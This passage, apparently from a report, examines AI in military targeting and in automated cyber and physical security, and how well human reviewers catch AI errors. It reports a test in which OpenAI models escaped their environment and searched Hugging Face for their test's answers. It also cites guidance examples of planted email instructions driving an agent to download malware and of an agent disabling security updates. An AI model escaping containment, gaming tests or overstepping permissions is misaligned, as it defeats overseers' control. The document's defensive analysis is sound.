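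AI may also have contributed by increasing the number of targets staff could process. If each part of the list had taken them hours, they might have attacked fewer targets that day, and perhaps not the school. But they might equally have worked through the same list with even less checking.

### Whether faster targeting harms more civilians

Speed has military value. American planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and an hour's delay can matter greatly when a mobile launcher is about to fire. The case for speed is much weaker when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years. In comments to Bloomberg, Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, similarly distinguished answering an attack from rushing to hit targets planned in advance, especially in an operation launched by choice. Planners sensibly updated the records of mobile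 sites first, but they could still have left unverified fixed sites off the first day's list.

AI could also reduce civilian harm. It can compare more pictures than people have time to examine, and a shared list prevents a unit from working with an old copy. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that the net effect will depend largely on how well military and political leaders ensure the quality of the systems and of human oversight. That is reasonable, and it means that the number of targets and the time spent on each matter as much as the software's accuracy. As with Lavender, a lower error rate can still lead to more mistaken strikes if the number of strikes grows faster than the error rate falls.

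Checking old target records against recent pictures could have saved the school, and it need not take long. Suppose 150 of 1,000 records carry a warning about their age, and an analyst needs 30 minutes to check each one. The work takes 75 hours, so ten analysts could finish it in a working day. If there is no time for that, the software could leave the 150 off the first day's list until someone has reviewed them. A commander who wanted to restore one would then have to give a reason, instead of just dismissing a warning.

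Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had caught some anomalies. Central Command would also need to know how many they miss, which it could find out by planting outdated records in a training list and counting those the functions fail to flag. Without such a test, the new functions would give staff who expected too much of Maven in February even more reason to trust it.

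## Automated response in cyber defence and physical security

Letting software act by itself is easier to justify in cyber defence than in air strikes, because a security team can reconnect a computer to its network in minutes but nobody can undo a strike. The case is especially strong when an intruder can encrypt files faster than an analyst can open an alert. It also depends on how much harm the action would do if the alarm were false and how fully someone could reverse it.

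| Response | What the software does | Cost of a false alarm | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer | Blocks every connection except one to the security team | The user stops working, or a server's customers lose service | Minutes |
| Lock an account | Refuses new logins | The owner loses access to everything behind the login | Minutes, once the owner proves who they are |
| Block traffic | Drops data to or from an address | Everyone who shares the address loses the connection | Seconds |
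| Install a software fix | Replaces part of a program | The program may crash or behave differently | Minutes to days |
| Lock a door | Holds the bolt shut | People may be trapped, or rescuers delayed | Seconds, but not the delay |
| Send a guard or drone | Gives a place to check | Another place goes unwatched | Minutes |

One response may not be enough. If an intruder has stolen an accountant's password, isolating the accountant's laptop does not stop the intruder from logging in on another computer. Locking the account stops the intruder only if the software also ends any sessions already open.

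### Fixed playbooks and agents that choose their own steps

A playbook is a sequence of steps that people write in advance. A company's playbook for stolen passwords might lock any account that logs in from two distant countries within an hour, end its open sessions and alert the owner's manager. Engineers can test every branch before using the playbook, but it would not respond to an intruder who logs in from the owner's city.

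An AI agent receives a goal, such as "contain this intrusion", and tools for tasks such as reading logs and isolating machines. A language model selects a step, receives the result and selects the next one. The agent can follow an intruder from a laptop to a file server even if nobody wrote a rule connecting the two. It is harder to test than fixed rules because identical prompts can lead to different actions, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) points out. One successful rehearsal is therefore weak evidence of what the agent will do in a real attack. In the same guidance, the directorate and agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider first whether a simpler solution would do.

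Containing an intrusion is often risky and sensitive. Separate advice for network defenders, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published the same month, is less restrictive. It suggests that AI could run several playbooks in parallel when incidents coincide, and would allow autonomous actions that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". One way to follow both documents is to let an agent investigate with read-only access but carry out only playbooks from an approved list. The company would know every action the agent could take, although it would still be hard to predict which playbook the agent would choose.

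It is unclear how many security teams already let AI act alone. The main figures come from *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey by Darktrace, which sells software that responds to attacks automatically. In the survey, 14% of security professionals said AI could act independently in their operations centre, 70% said it could act with human approval, and 13% said it only made recommendations. Chief information security officers reported independent action more often (18%) than threat analysts did (9%). Darktrace suggests that executives overestimate their organisations' technology, but the two groups may work for different organisations.

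### When to isolate a machine without asking

Suppose software estimates the probability *p* that a machine is compromised. Let *C* be the cost of isolating a healthy machine and *L* the loss that isolation prevents if the machine really is compromised. Isolating the machine has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and leaving it connected has an expected cost of *pL*. Isolation is cheaper when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

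The threshold is very different for two machines at the invented company:

| | *C* | *L* | Isolate above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $200 | $20,000 | 1% |
| Production server | $50,000 | $100,000 | 33% |

If every isolated laptop had a 1% chance of being compromised, 99 out of 100 would be healthy. The company would lose $19,800 in working time on the healthy laptops and save $20,000 on the compromised one, for a net gain of $200.

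The formula includes the cost of isolation only for healthy machines, because the company would have to take a compromised one offline for cleaning anyway. If isolation costs the same in both cases, as the container inspection at the port did, the threshold is *C* / *L*. The laptop's threshold is still 1%, but the server's rises to 50%.

The probabilities also have to be well calibrated. If the software gives each of ten servers a 40% chance of being compromised but only two of them are, isolating all ten prevents $200,000 in losses but costs $400,000 in needless outages. Finally, the formula assumes that isolation prevents the whole loss. If the intruder has already copied half of the valuable data, isolating the server saves only $50,000, and the threshold for isolating it rises from 33% to 50%.

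Crossing the threshold makes isolation better than doing nothing, but asking an analyst first may be better still. Suppose an analyst always reaches the right answer after half an hour, and an intruder does $20,000 of extra damage to the server in that time. Ignoring the analyst's pay, acting at once is cheaper than asking only when

*p* > 50,000 / (50,000 + 20,000) = 71%.

If the intruder can do $80,000 of damage in half an hour, the figure falls to 38%. For the laptop, with $5,000 of damage, it is about 4%. The server's 33% threshold therefore matters mainly when nobody is available to ask, such as at night.

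A third option is to isolate the server first and have the analyst check it immediately afterwards. If a half-hour outage of a healthy server costs $5,000 instead of $50,000, isolating before review is worthwhile when the probability of compromise is above 5,000 / (5,000 + 20,000) = 20%. Fast review lets the company act sooner and on weaker evidence, provided the server can return to service after half an hour.

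### When a thousand alarms have one cause

The calculation changes if the software would isolate many machines at once. Suppose 1,000 of the company's laptops raise the same alert, each with a 5% probability of compromise. Each laptop exceeds the 1% threshold on its own. But the alerts probably share a cause. Either a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) has infected all the laptops, or a faulty detection rule has flagged a harmless update on all of them.

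Isolating every laptop would stop work across the company, since nobody could cover for absent colleagues. If this raises the cost of a false alarm from $200 to $2,000 per laptop, the total is $2 million. With $20 million at risk from the worm, the threshold becomes 2 / (2 + 20), or 9%, and a 5% chance of attack no longer justifies isolation. But if the worm would also close the company for a month, raising the loss to $60 million, the threshold falls to about 3% and a 5% chance is enough again. The company should estimate both totals in advance, because nobody will have time during an attack.

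It could also let the software isolate 20 laptops and then pause while an analyst examines one. Because the alerts share a cause, the analyst can learn a great deal about the other 999 from that one laptop. A real worm could do damage during the pause, so the limit should be looser for alerts that suggest files are already being encrypted.

### Software that writes its own fixes

Isolation limits the damage from an attack, while a software fix, or patch, removes the flaw that let the attacker in. DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested automated patching in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked on real open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in these programs. The systems earned points for inputs that triggered a flaw and more points for patches that removed it.

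| | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 54 of 63 | 43 of 63 |
| Real flaws, DARPA's count | 18 | 11 |
| Real flaws, later count by Zhang and colleagues | 25 | 12 |

The planted-flaw results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. The announcement says they patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but 68% is the share of all 63 flaws, and they patched 80% of those they found. These totals combine seven systems, so a buyer of one should expect lower rates. In the 2024 semifinal, which used other programs, the teams found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%.

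DARPA reported an average of 45 minutes per patch and a cost of about $152 per task, where a task is any successful submission, including one that only proves a flaw exists. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. The per-flaw figure overstates what a single system would need to spend, because seven teams repeated much of the same work.

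The 45 minutes also covers only creating the patch. An official at ARPA-H, the health research agency that ran the challenge with DARPA, said that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors (Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports). Writing patches faster will help little where most of that time goes on testing and scheduling equipment downtime.

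### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

An automatic test of a patch checks that the program still builds, the known attack now fails and normal functions work. To see how much such tests miss, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, gave the 63 planted flaws to two coding agents outside the competition and had experts read the patches that passed. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, produced passing patches for 53 flaws, of which 20 (38%) were wrong. A simpler agent produced passing patches for 57, of which 26 (46%) were wrong.

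Some of these patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others closed one route to the flaw but left another open. A patch that leaves a route open is especially dangerous to rely on, because the company's records will list the flaw as fixed. Another patch made an image library draw the wrong colours at the edges, and one caused a program to leak memory.

The competition's top two systems did better, with about 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. More accurate systems tended to try several attacks against each patch, run the patched program on many unusual inputs, or have a language model criticise the patch. All the patches from the team Shellphish were correct, but Zhang and colleagues think this was partly because of its strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched. Two other teams submitted bursts of invalid patches, and fewer than a third of their patches overall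 were valid.

Reliability affected the ranking even more than patch quality. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points, while the runner-up scored 219.4. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space to build, which probably disabled two of the strongest systems for the rest of the contest. Another team's system ran out of memory and never recovered. A single basic technique could find about half of the planted flaws, so the final tested steady work on many programs more than skill on hard cases. Testing reliability is realistic for defenders, because an attacker can also try to exhaust a response system's memory or computing budget.

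The teams have since worked on software in everyday use, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori, which came third, had agreements with fewer than five operators. Many run customised equipment and struggle to test any patch on it, so they may benefit more from software that checks patches than from software that writes them.

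### False alarms and deliberate provocation

If an automated system isolates a machine because of a false alarm, it can cut off a service that customers depend on. The simplest safeguard is a time limit, after which the isolation ends unless someone renews it. But if the only analyst is asleep, the time limit can also let an intruder back in. A company might therefore keep an ordinary laptop isolated until someone checks it, but reconnect a server that runs a hospital's drug orders after ten minutes, with closer monitoring and access only to the systems the hospital needs.

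Attackers can also trigger a defence on purpose. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees locks any account after five wrong passwords. An attacker who knows the account names can lock out the whole company with 25,000 login attempts, without guessing any passwords. Someone who forges a payment provider's address on hostile traffic may cause a firewall to block the provider. The company can slow down the source of the login attempts instead of locking the accounts, keep a list of partners that software may not block, and cap the number of accounts that it may lock in an hour. However, the list also prevents the software from blocking an intruder who has broken into a listed partner.

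### Planted instructions and excessive permissions

An attacker can plant instructions in the logs and emails that an agent reads, as can happen with chatbots in intelligence work, but the consequences are more direct when the software can act. The joint guidance gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Filters catch some planted instructions, but a company should not rely on them alone.

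A stronger safeguard is to divide the work between two programs. The first reads untrusted text but cannot act. It passes on only a machine's number and one of four fixed verdicts, such as "isolate" or "no action". The second program checks this message against the rules and acts on it without receiving the original text. An attacker may still trick the first program into choosing the wrong verdict but cannot insert a new command, such as one to delete the backups.

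Excessive permissions increase the damage that a small mistake or trick can cause. In another fictional scenario from the guidance, a company gives a patching agent broad power to change files. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, destroying records that investigators might need. The employee could not have deleted the logs directly but was able to do so through the agent's permissions.

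The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several limits that would have stopped this:

- Give the agent access only to the files it needs for patching, and no power to alter logs.
- Issue credentials that expire when the job ends.
- Check permission for every request, instead of once when the agent starts.
- Hold any request to delete logs until a person has approved it.

Narrow permissions also help when nobody intends harm. The guidance describes an agent that is told to keep a system running for as long as possible and disables security updates because they require restarts. The company could forbid that shortcut, but it can't list every other one in advance.

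Technical limits can fail. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software to get from their testing environment to the internet. They then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the solution to their test. The incident shows that a software barrier may contain a flaw that a capable agent can find. It does not show how often a deployed agent would do this, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that normally restrict such activity. The directorate still encourages defenders to use agents, but recommends overlapping controls, continuous monitoring and a way to halt an agent partway through a task.

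### One faulty change on every computer

Automated patching can spread a faulty patch as quickly as a working one. If a patch crashes 2% of the computers that receive it, a company that installs it on all 10,000 of its computers at once would crash about 200. In a staged release, the company installs the patch on a small group first and waits to see whether problems appear before continuing.

| First group | Chance of at least one crash | Expected crashes |
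|---|---|---|
| 50 computers | 64% | 1 |
| 200 computers | 98% | 4 |

If a patch crashes 2% of machines, the chance of at least one crash in a trial group of *n* machines is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This formula assumes that the group is a random sample. If the patch only crashes machines with an old printer driver, and the first 200 machines all belong to the IT department, which has newer drivers, the trial may reveal nothing. A one-day wait also won't reveal a fault that appears only when the accounts department closes its books at the end of the month.

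Staging the patch leaves the remaining 9,800 computers exposed while the company waits. This matters little if nobody is exploiting the flaw. If attacks have already begun, the company can shorten the wait or temporarily block the traffic that reaches the flaw, since a block is easier to reverse than a patch.

Rollback returns a system to an earlier version and brings back the original flaw, so the temporary block has to stay in place. Engineers need to rehearse rollback, because a computer that no longer starts may not be able to receive the old version over the network. Restoring a database from a backup can also erase orders customers have placed since the backup was made. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore wants a person to approve destructive or irreversible recovery steps, including system restoration and data rollback, even where software triggers other repairs automatically.

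### Pumps, doors and guards

Reconnecting a machine does not undo harm in the physical world. If software isolates the controller of a water pump, a tank may overflow before anyone restores the connection. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, covers computers that monitor or control physical equipment, including fire controls, building management and door access systems as well as industrial machinery.

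The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of such equipment unless a human is in the loop, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Each AI-enabled process should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. This works only if staff can still run the equipment by hand, and CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills. At the waterworks, operators could practise running the pump manually every month and check the software's readings against a separate gauge.

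The cost formula stops being useful when the automated response is to lock a door. The software might trap an intruder in a corridor, but it might also trap employees during a fire, and no sensible value of *C* can represent their deaths. The building's owner should therefore set a fixed rule that applies whatever the probability. For example, the fire alarm could release the exits through its own wiring, so that they open even if the access software has failed or an attacker controls it. Doors can also lock against entry from outside while still opening from inside.

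Sending a guard is easier to reverse but leaves another place unprotected. Suppose a depot has one guard at its main gate, and cameras raise 20 false alarms in a ten-hour night. If the guard spends ten minutes on each, nobody watches the gate for 200 minutes, a third of the night. A thief could also draw the guard away by throwing stones at the far fence, then enter through the gate.

The depot could send a drone first, and the guard would leave only if its pictures showed a person. The pictures provide a second, independent check, though fog or darkness may defeat the drone's camera as well as the fixed ones. Because a few false alarms use little more than battery charge, the depot can send the drone at a much lower probability that the alarm is real than it would require to send the guard. As in the Baltimore County case, the message to the guard should indicate whether anyone has confirmed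 the alarm.

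## How well people catch the errors of AI advice

Having a person confirm an alarm before a guard sets out is useful only if that person would notice a mistake. A well-known failure of such a check occurred in the 2003 Iraq war, when American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and later an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Of the 11 engagements involving US units, nine destroyed Iraqi missiles and two (18%) destroyed these aircraft, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory.

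The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the campaign, more than 4,000 for each missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft, a false positive rate of about one in 20,000 flights. Because real targets were so rare, even that low rate reduced precision to 82%.

Crews had few ways to check the software. The radio system meant to identify friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and some batteries had weak communication links even to their own headquarters. The Defense Science Board also found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, when crews have no time to deliberate, but not an operation with many friendly aircraft in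 the area.

Hawley traces the problem back many years. Tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the fault, and crew training never included the warnings. That training relied on rote drills, and the army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. He therefore warns against blaming the operators too much, since in one sense they did what the army had taught them.

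Having more people involved did not prevent the loss of the F/A-18. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook it for a missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database. People who see similar data through similar software can easily make the same mistake, so agreement among three operators may be little more reliable than one operator's judgement.

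The two shootdowns do not show how often Patriot crews caught the software's errors. If the software misclassified only those two aircraft during the war, the crews caught none of its errors. If it misclassified 20 and the crews rejected 18 of those classifications, they caught 90%. In an experiment, the organisers know which advice is wrong, so they can count how many errors people catch and how many they miss.

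### An aircraft test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided from the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, after giving an answer, they received a suggestion from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

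Participants changed 23% of their answers after a suggestion. When the suggestion came from an AI, the probability of a change was 20% for people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more background, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more discerning.

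With only two possible answers, every changed answer either corrects an error or creates one, so these percentages measure the influence of the advice rather than how well people judged it. The share of changes that were improvements comes closer to measuring judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share was about half for those with little AI background and nearly 70% for those with the most.

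### Cadets and wrong advice

A group of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test in May 2025. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. It measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer from the picture.

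| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer when AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| The same, as a rough share of people who were right at first | 11% | 35% |

The second row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI. The third row is a rough calculation. Only people who were right at first could be misled, because the wrong advice agreed with anyone who had already chosen the wrong answer. If cadets were right at first as often as in practice, 77 of every 100 could have been misled, and about eight were. The other 23 would have started with the wrong answer and received advice that confirmed it. In total, about 31 of the 100 would have ended up wrong, most of them without the advice changing their answer.

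The cadets clearly resisted wrong advice better than the young public, but the comparison does not show why. The cadets were much better at the task, whereas the young public did little better than chance in practice, and people who are guessing have little reason to reject a suggestion. The surveys also took place three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may have helped but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

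### Rejecting sound advice

The opposite error, often called algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when it is right. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44% of trials with cadets and 45% with the young public. These figures are probably far too high. The cadets' figure is 229 of 516 trials, and the advice was right in only about half of those, which would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten. But 516 is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change.

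*Black Box Warfare (2026)*, in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, studies a task closer to real targeting. Researchers built a replica of a military targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, but doesn't give the size of the effect.

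This result appears to conflict with the officers' accounts of approving Lavender's names in about 20 seconds. Both may be accurate, because participants in an experiment have no commander waiting for targets. Rejecting a recommendation because many civilians would die is also a failure only if the strike was justified, and it can be sound judgement even if the software identified the target correctly.

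People may also ignore the advice. The Australian Army Research Centre recorded what participants did in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. Its findings suggest that researchers should not assume users always take an aid's data into account.

Rejecting correct information can be as deadly as accepting an error. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

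Surveys of trust help to explain such choices but do not show whether an officer would notice a wrong recommendation. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems with varying features. The officers trusted AI more if it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, left people some control and came under international oversight. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that service members questioned the merits of working with machines in a hypothetical war against a comparably strong opponent. An officer who trusts a system because others oversee it might check it less carefully.

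### When the pair does worse than one partner alone

Lushenko cites research from 2024 in which human–machine teams did worse than the more capable partner would have done alone, even though a person and a program can make different mistakes and so might do better together than either would alone.

In an invented example, software labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 900 right, while an analyst working alone would get 800 right. When the analyst reviews the software's labels, she corrects 40 of the 100 wrong ones but also changes 60 of the 900 right ones. Together they get 880 right, which is better than the analyst alone but worse than the software alone. To improve on the software, she would have to correct more wrong labels than she spoiled right ones.

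The kind of error also matters. If the 40 repaired labels had marked buses as military trucks, and the 60 new errors mark military trucks as buses, the pair may be safer even though it makes more mistakes.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that human oversight can achieve. People can take over when the software fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. An air defence crew might be good at taking over when a screen goes blank, because the failure is obvious, but poor at detecting a wrong label, because it looks just like a right one.

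### Conditions that change the result

**Time and workload.** In the nine-country test, people changed their answers more often in harder rounds. With AI advice, the increase was about 3.5 percentage points. Difficulty depended on both the time limit and hidden parts of the aircraft, so the increase cannot be attributed to time alone.

In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check the marks that AI had given to 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops explored how people experienced the work rather than how many errors they caught.

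**Skill.** People with perfect practice scores changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong. In the small 2025 study of phishing emails and intrusions described earlier, a language model mainly helped non-experts. The people who benefit most from advice may therefore be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced algorithm aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. A useful test of an explanation is whether it helps people distinguish good advice from bad. For example, if an explanation raised acceptance of correct recommendations from 70% to 85% and of wrong ones from 40% to 55%, it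 would have increased people's trust without helping them tell the two apart.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and paying attention to testing is sensible in ordinary life. In the experiment, however, sources described as tested were wrong as often as the others, so the label could not help cadets judge which advice to follow. Telling users how often each kind of output is right, as the Microsoft phishing trial did, helps more, provided the figures come from conditions like their own.

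Participants in both aircraft tests had to answer before they saw any advice. This gave them a judgement of their own to defend and let the researchers see when advice changed an answer. Many operational systems show the recommendation first, so people may follow wrong advice more often in real use than in these tests. Neither test had a group that saw the advice first, so they do not show how much the order matters. Answering first also takes longer, which may be acceptable when planning a strike but not when responding to an incoming missile.

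### From a twelve-minute survey to a night shift

The cadets typically took 12 minutes to complete the survey, so it could not measure how attention changes late in a long shift. They were also in no danger, and wrong answers had no consequences. Danger and responsibility might make people more careful, or might cause the kind of stress that Kahn and colleagues describe aboard the Vincennes. The experiments do not show which effect would be stronger.

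The advice in the aircraft tests was also wrong about half the time, while a tool that armed forces or police put into service should be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A guard who has seen 300 correct alerts in a row has less reason to examine the next one closely. People may therefore catch a smaller share of errors in everyday work than they did in these tests.

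The tests also covered only wrong suggestions that people could accept or reject. They did not measure the other part of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a camera operator sees no alert and stops watching the screen.

### Fourteen minutes for each case

Of the conditions that affect how well people catch errors, time is the easiest for managers to calculate. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) distinguishes how decision support in war shapes people's responses to recommendations from how it expands the scale and speed of attacks. The two effects are connected because a faster flow of recommendations leaves less time to examine each one.

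Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 recommendations a day, roughly the pace of the first day of the Iran war, and has 20 reviewers who each work 12 hours. They would have 14.4 minutes per case, about the same as the Maven team of that size. If two people had to check every case separately, each would have 7.2 minutes.

Even these figures assume that reviewers spend the whole shift on cases. If meals, rest and handover take two hours of each shift, the time falls to 12 minutes per case, or 6 minutes per reviewer if two people review each case. Reviewers also have less time than average during busy periods. If ten reviewers are on duty when 300 recommendations arrive within two hours, they have four minutes for each.

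Now suppose 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong.

| Share of errors caught | Caught | Left | Errors among approved cases, if reviewers approve all sound ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 10% | 5 | 45 | 4.5% |
| 40% | 20 | 30 | 3.1% |

A person has approved each recommendation in every row, so a reader cannot tell from the presence of a human in the loop whether the check removes 20 errors or five.

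A second reviewer may help less than expected. If two reviewers each caught 40% of errors independently, 18 of the 50 errors would remain (0.6 × 0.6 × 50). But if splitting the review time between them lowered each person's catch rate to 25%, about 28 would remain, only slightly fewer than the 30 left by one reviewer with all the time.

Some errors may look convincing to every reviewer. Suppose 25 of 50 errors in AI advice come from an outdated database that all the reviewers use, and each reviewer catches 80% of the other 25. One reviewer then catches 40% of all the errors. Two reviewers together miss 26, because neither can catch the 25 from the database. They would miss 18 if each had an independent 40% chance of catching any given error.

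### Measuring the catch rate with seeded cases

The headquarters can measure the catch rate instead of assuming it is 40%. A separate team prepares cases with known answers and mixes them, unlabeled, into the ordinary work. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations in these cases that reviewers reject.

Reviewing ten such cases a day would take about 144 minutes, or 1% of the time available. If reviewers reject 120 of 300 cases in a month, their measured catch rate is 40%, and the true rate is plausibly between about 34% and 46%. Rejecting eight of 20 cases in a single exercise would also give 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%.

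The team should seed sound recommendations as well as flawed ones, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. If reviewers reject 5% of sound recommendations, the headquarters loses about 48 of its 950 sound recommendations each day.

Results for different kinds of error are more useful than one average:

| Seeded error | Cases | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong coordinates | 100 | 80 |
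| Misidentified vehicle | 100 | 30 |
| Outdated record | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 300 | 120 |

These reviewers catch most wrong coordinates but miss nine in ten outdated records, the kind of error behind the strike on the school in Minab. More time might not help them catch outdated records if they have no recent pictures to check against. The headquarters can also compare how well reviewers catch errors at the start and end of shifts, by day and night, and in quiet and busy hours, which no short laboratory test can do.

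Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble real ones. If every planted error is an obvious misspelling, reviewers will learn to look for misspellings and the catch rate will be misleadingly high. The team should base test cases on past mistakes and keep them rare, since a queue full of errors would make reviewers unusually alert. Reviewers should know that testing takes place but not which cases are tests. Knowing this may make them more careful, so the measured catch rate applies to a team that expects testing and could overstate how many errors reviewers would catch if the testing stopped.

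A seeded case must never lead to real action. In a security operations centre, software can withdraw a false alert as soon as the analyst has decided on it. For air strikes, a planted target reaching an aircraft would be so serious that the tests belong on a separate system that cannot send orders. This is less realistic, but planners can still give reviewers the same number of cases and the same screens as in real work, and have them work a full night shift.

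Planting errors in AI advice tests reviewers only on the kinds of error the team thought to include. To find other kinds, investigators can recheck a random sample of approved recommendations against sources the reviewers did not have.

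## Organising human oversight for each role

Planted errors measure how well reviewers perform under their current working conditions. Managers set most of those conditions before the first case arrives, when they decide who reviews which output, what evidence reviewers see and how much time they have, so even competent reviewers can fail if their work is badly organised.

### A procedure for any output

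An organisation should take these steps for each output separately:

1. Record the output's role, who may use it and for which decisions.
2. Name the person who reviews it, and a deputy for nights and absences.
3. Give the reviewer the evidence behind the output and enough time to examine it.
4. Give the reviewer authority to refuse a single output and to stop the whole system.
5. Log each output, the decision on it and the reason.
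6. Audit random samples of approved, refused and unflagged cases.
7. Review the arrangement after every incident and every change of use.

At the invented port, the contraband score might be recorded as a prediction that customs officers may use to choose containers for inspection, but that nobody may use to search or question a driver. If the police asked for the scores, someone would have to sign a change to the record, whereas without a record the new use could begin with an email.

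The third step sets a limit on the number of cases. Suppose an officer needs four minutes to read a manifest, look at the exporter's earlier shipments and decide on a hold. Two officers who each have six hours a day for this work can handle

2 × 360 / 4 = 180 proposed holds.

If a lower threshold raises the number of holds to 300, reviewers have only 2.4 minutes for each. The manager should decide in advance what happens when there are more than 180 holds. The port could raise the threshold, add staff, or let the extra holds take effect without review and supervise them as automatic actions.

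Even with the authority to refuse, tired officers will tend to approve if a refusal takes a written reason and a call to a supervisor while an approval takes one click. Asking for a one-line reason in both cases removes that difference. Any officer on duty should also be able to stop the program that places holds, but only the manager should restart it. The port needs a plan for the hours without the program, such as choosing 20 containers at random, or staff will hesitate to stop a system the gate depends on.

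A useful log shows what reviewers saw as well as what they decided. For each hold, it would contain the score, the threshold, the software version, the date of the data, the documents the officer opened and how long the officer spent on them. Such a log could show whether the people who approved the Minab strike saw the warnings about old records.

Even a clean audit leaves some doubt. The highest error rate *p* that is still plausible after *n* random cases without an error is roughly the one that would produce such a sample one time in 20:

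(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If auditors recheck 60 approved holds and find that officers were right to approve them all, the true error rate could still be about 5%. With 300 holds and no errors, it could be about 1%. An error rate of 5% would be a nuisance at the port, where it would mean nine unjustified holds a day. Among 1,000 air strikes, it would mean 50 unjustified attacks, so a headquarters would need to check a far larger sample.

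### What differs between the roles

| | Analysis | Prediction | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before use | Trace claims to their sources and have a second reader examine the originals | Test on later cases from the place of use | Approve each action or set limits in advance |
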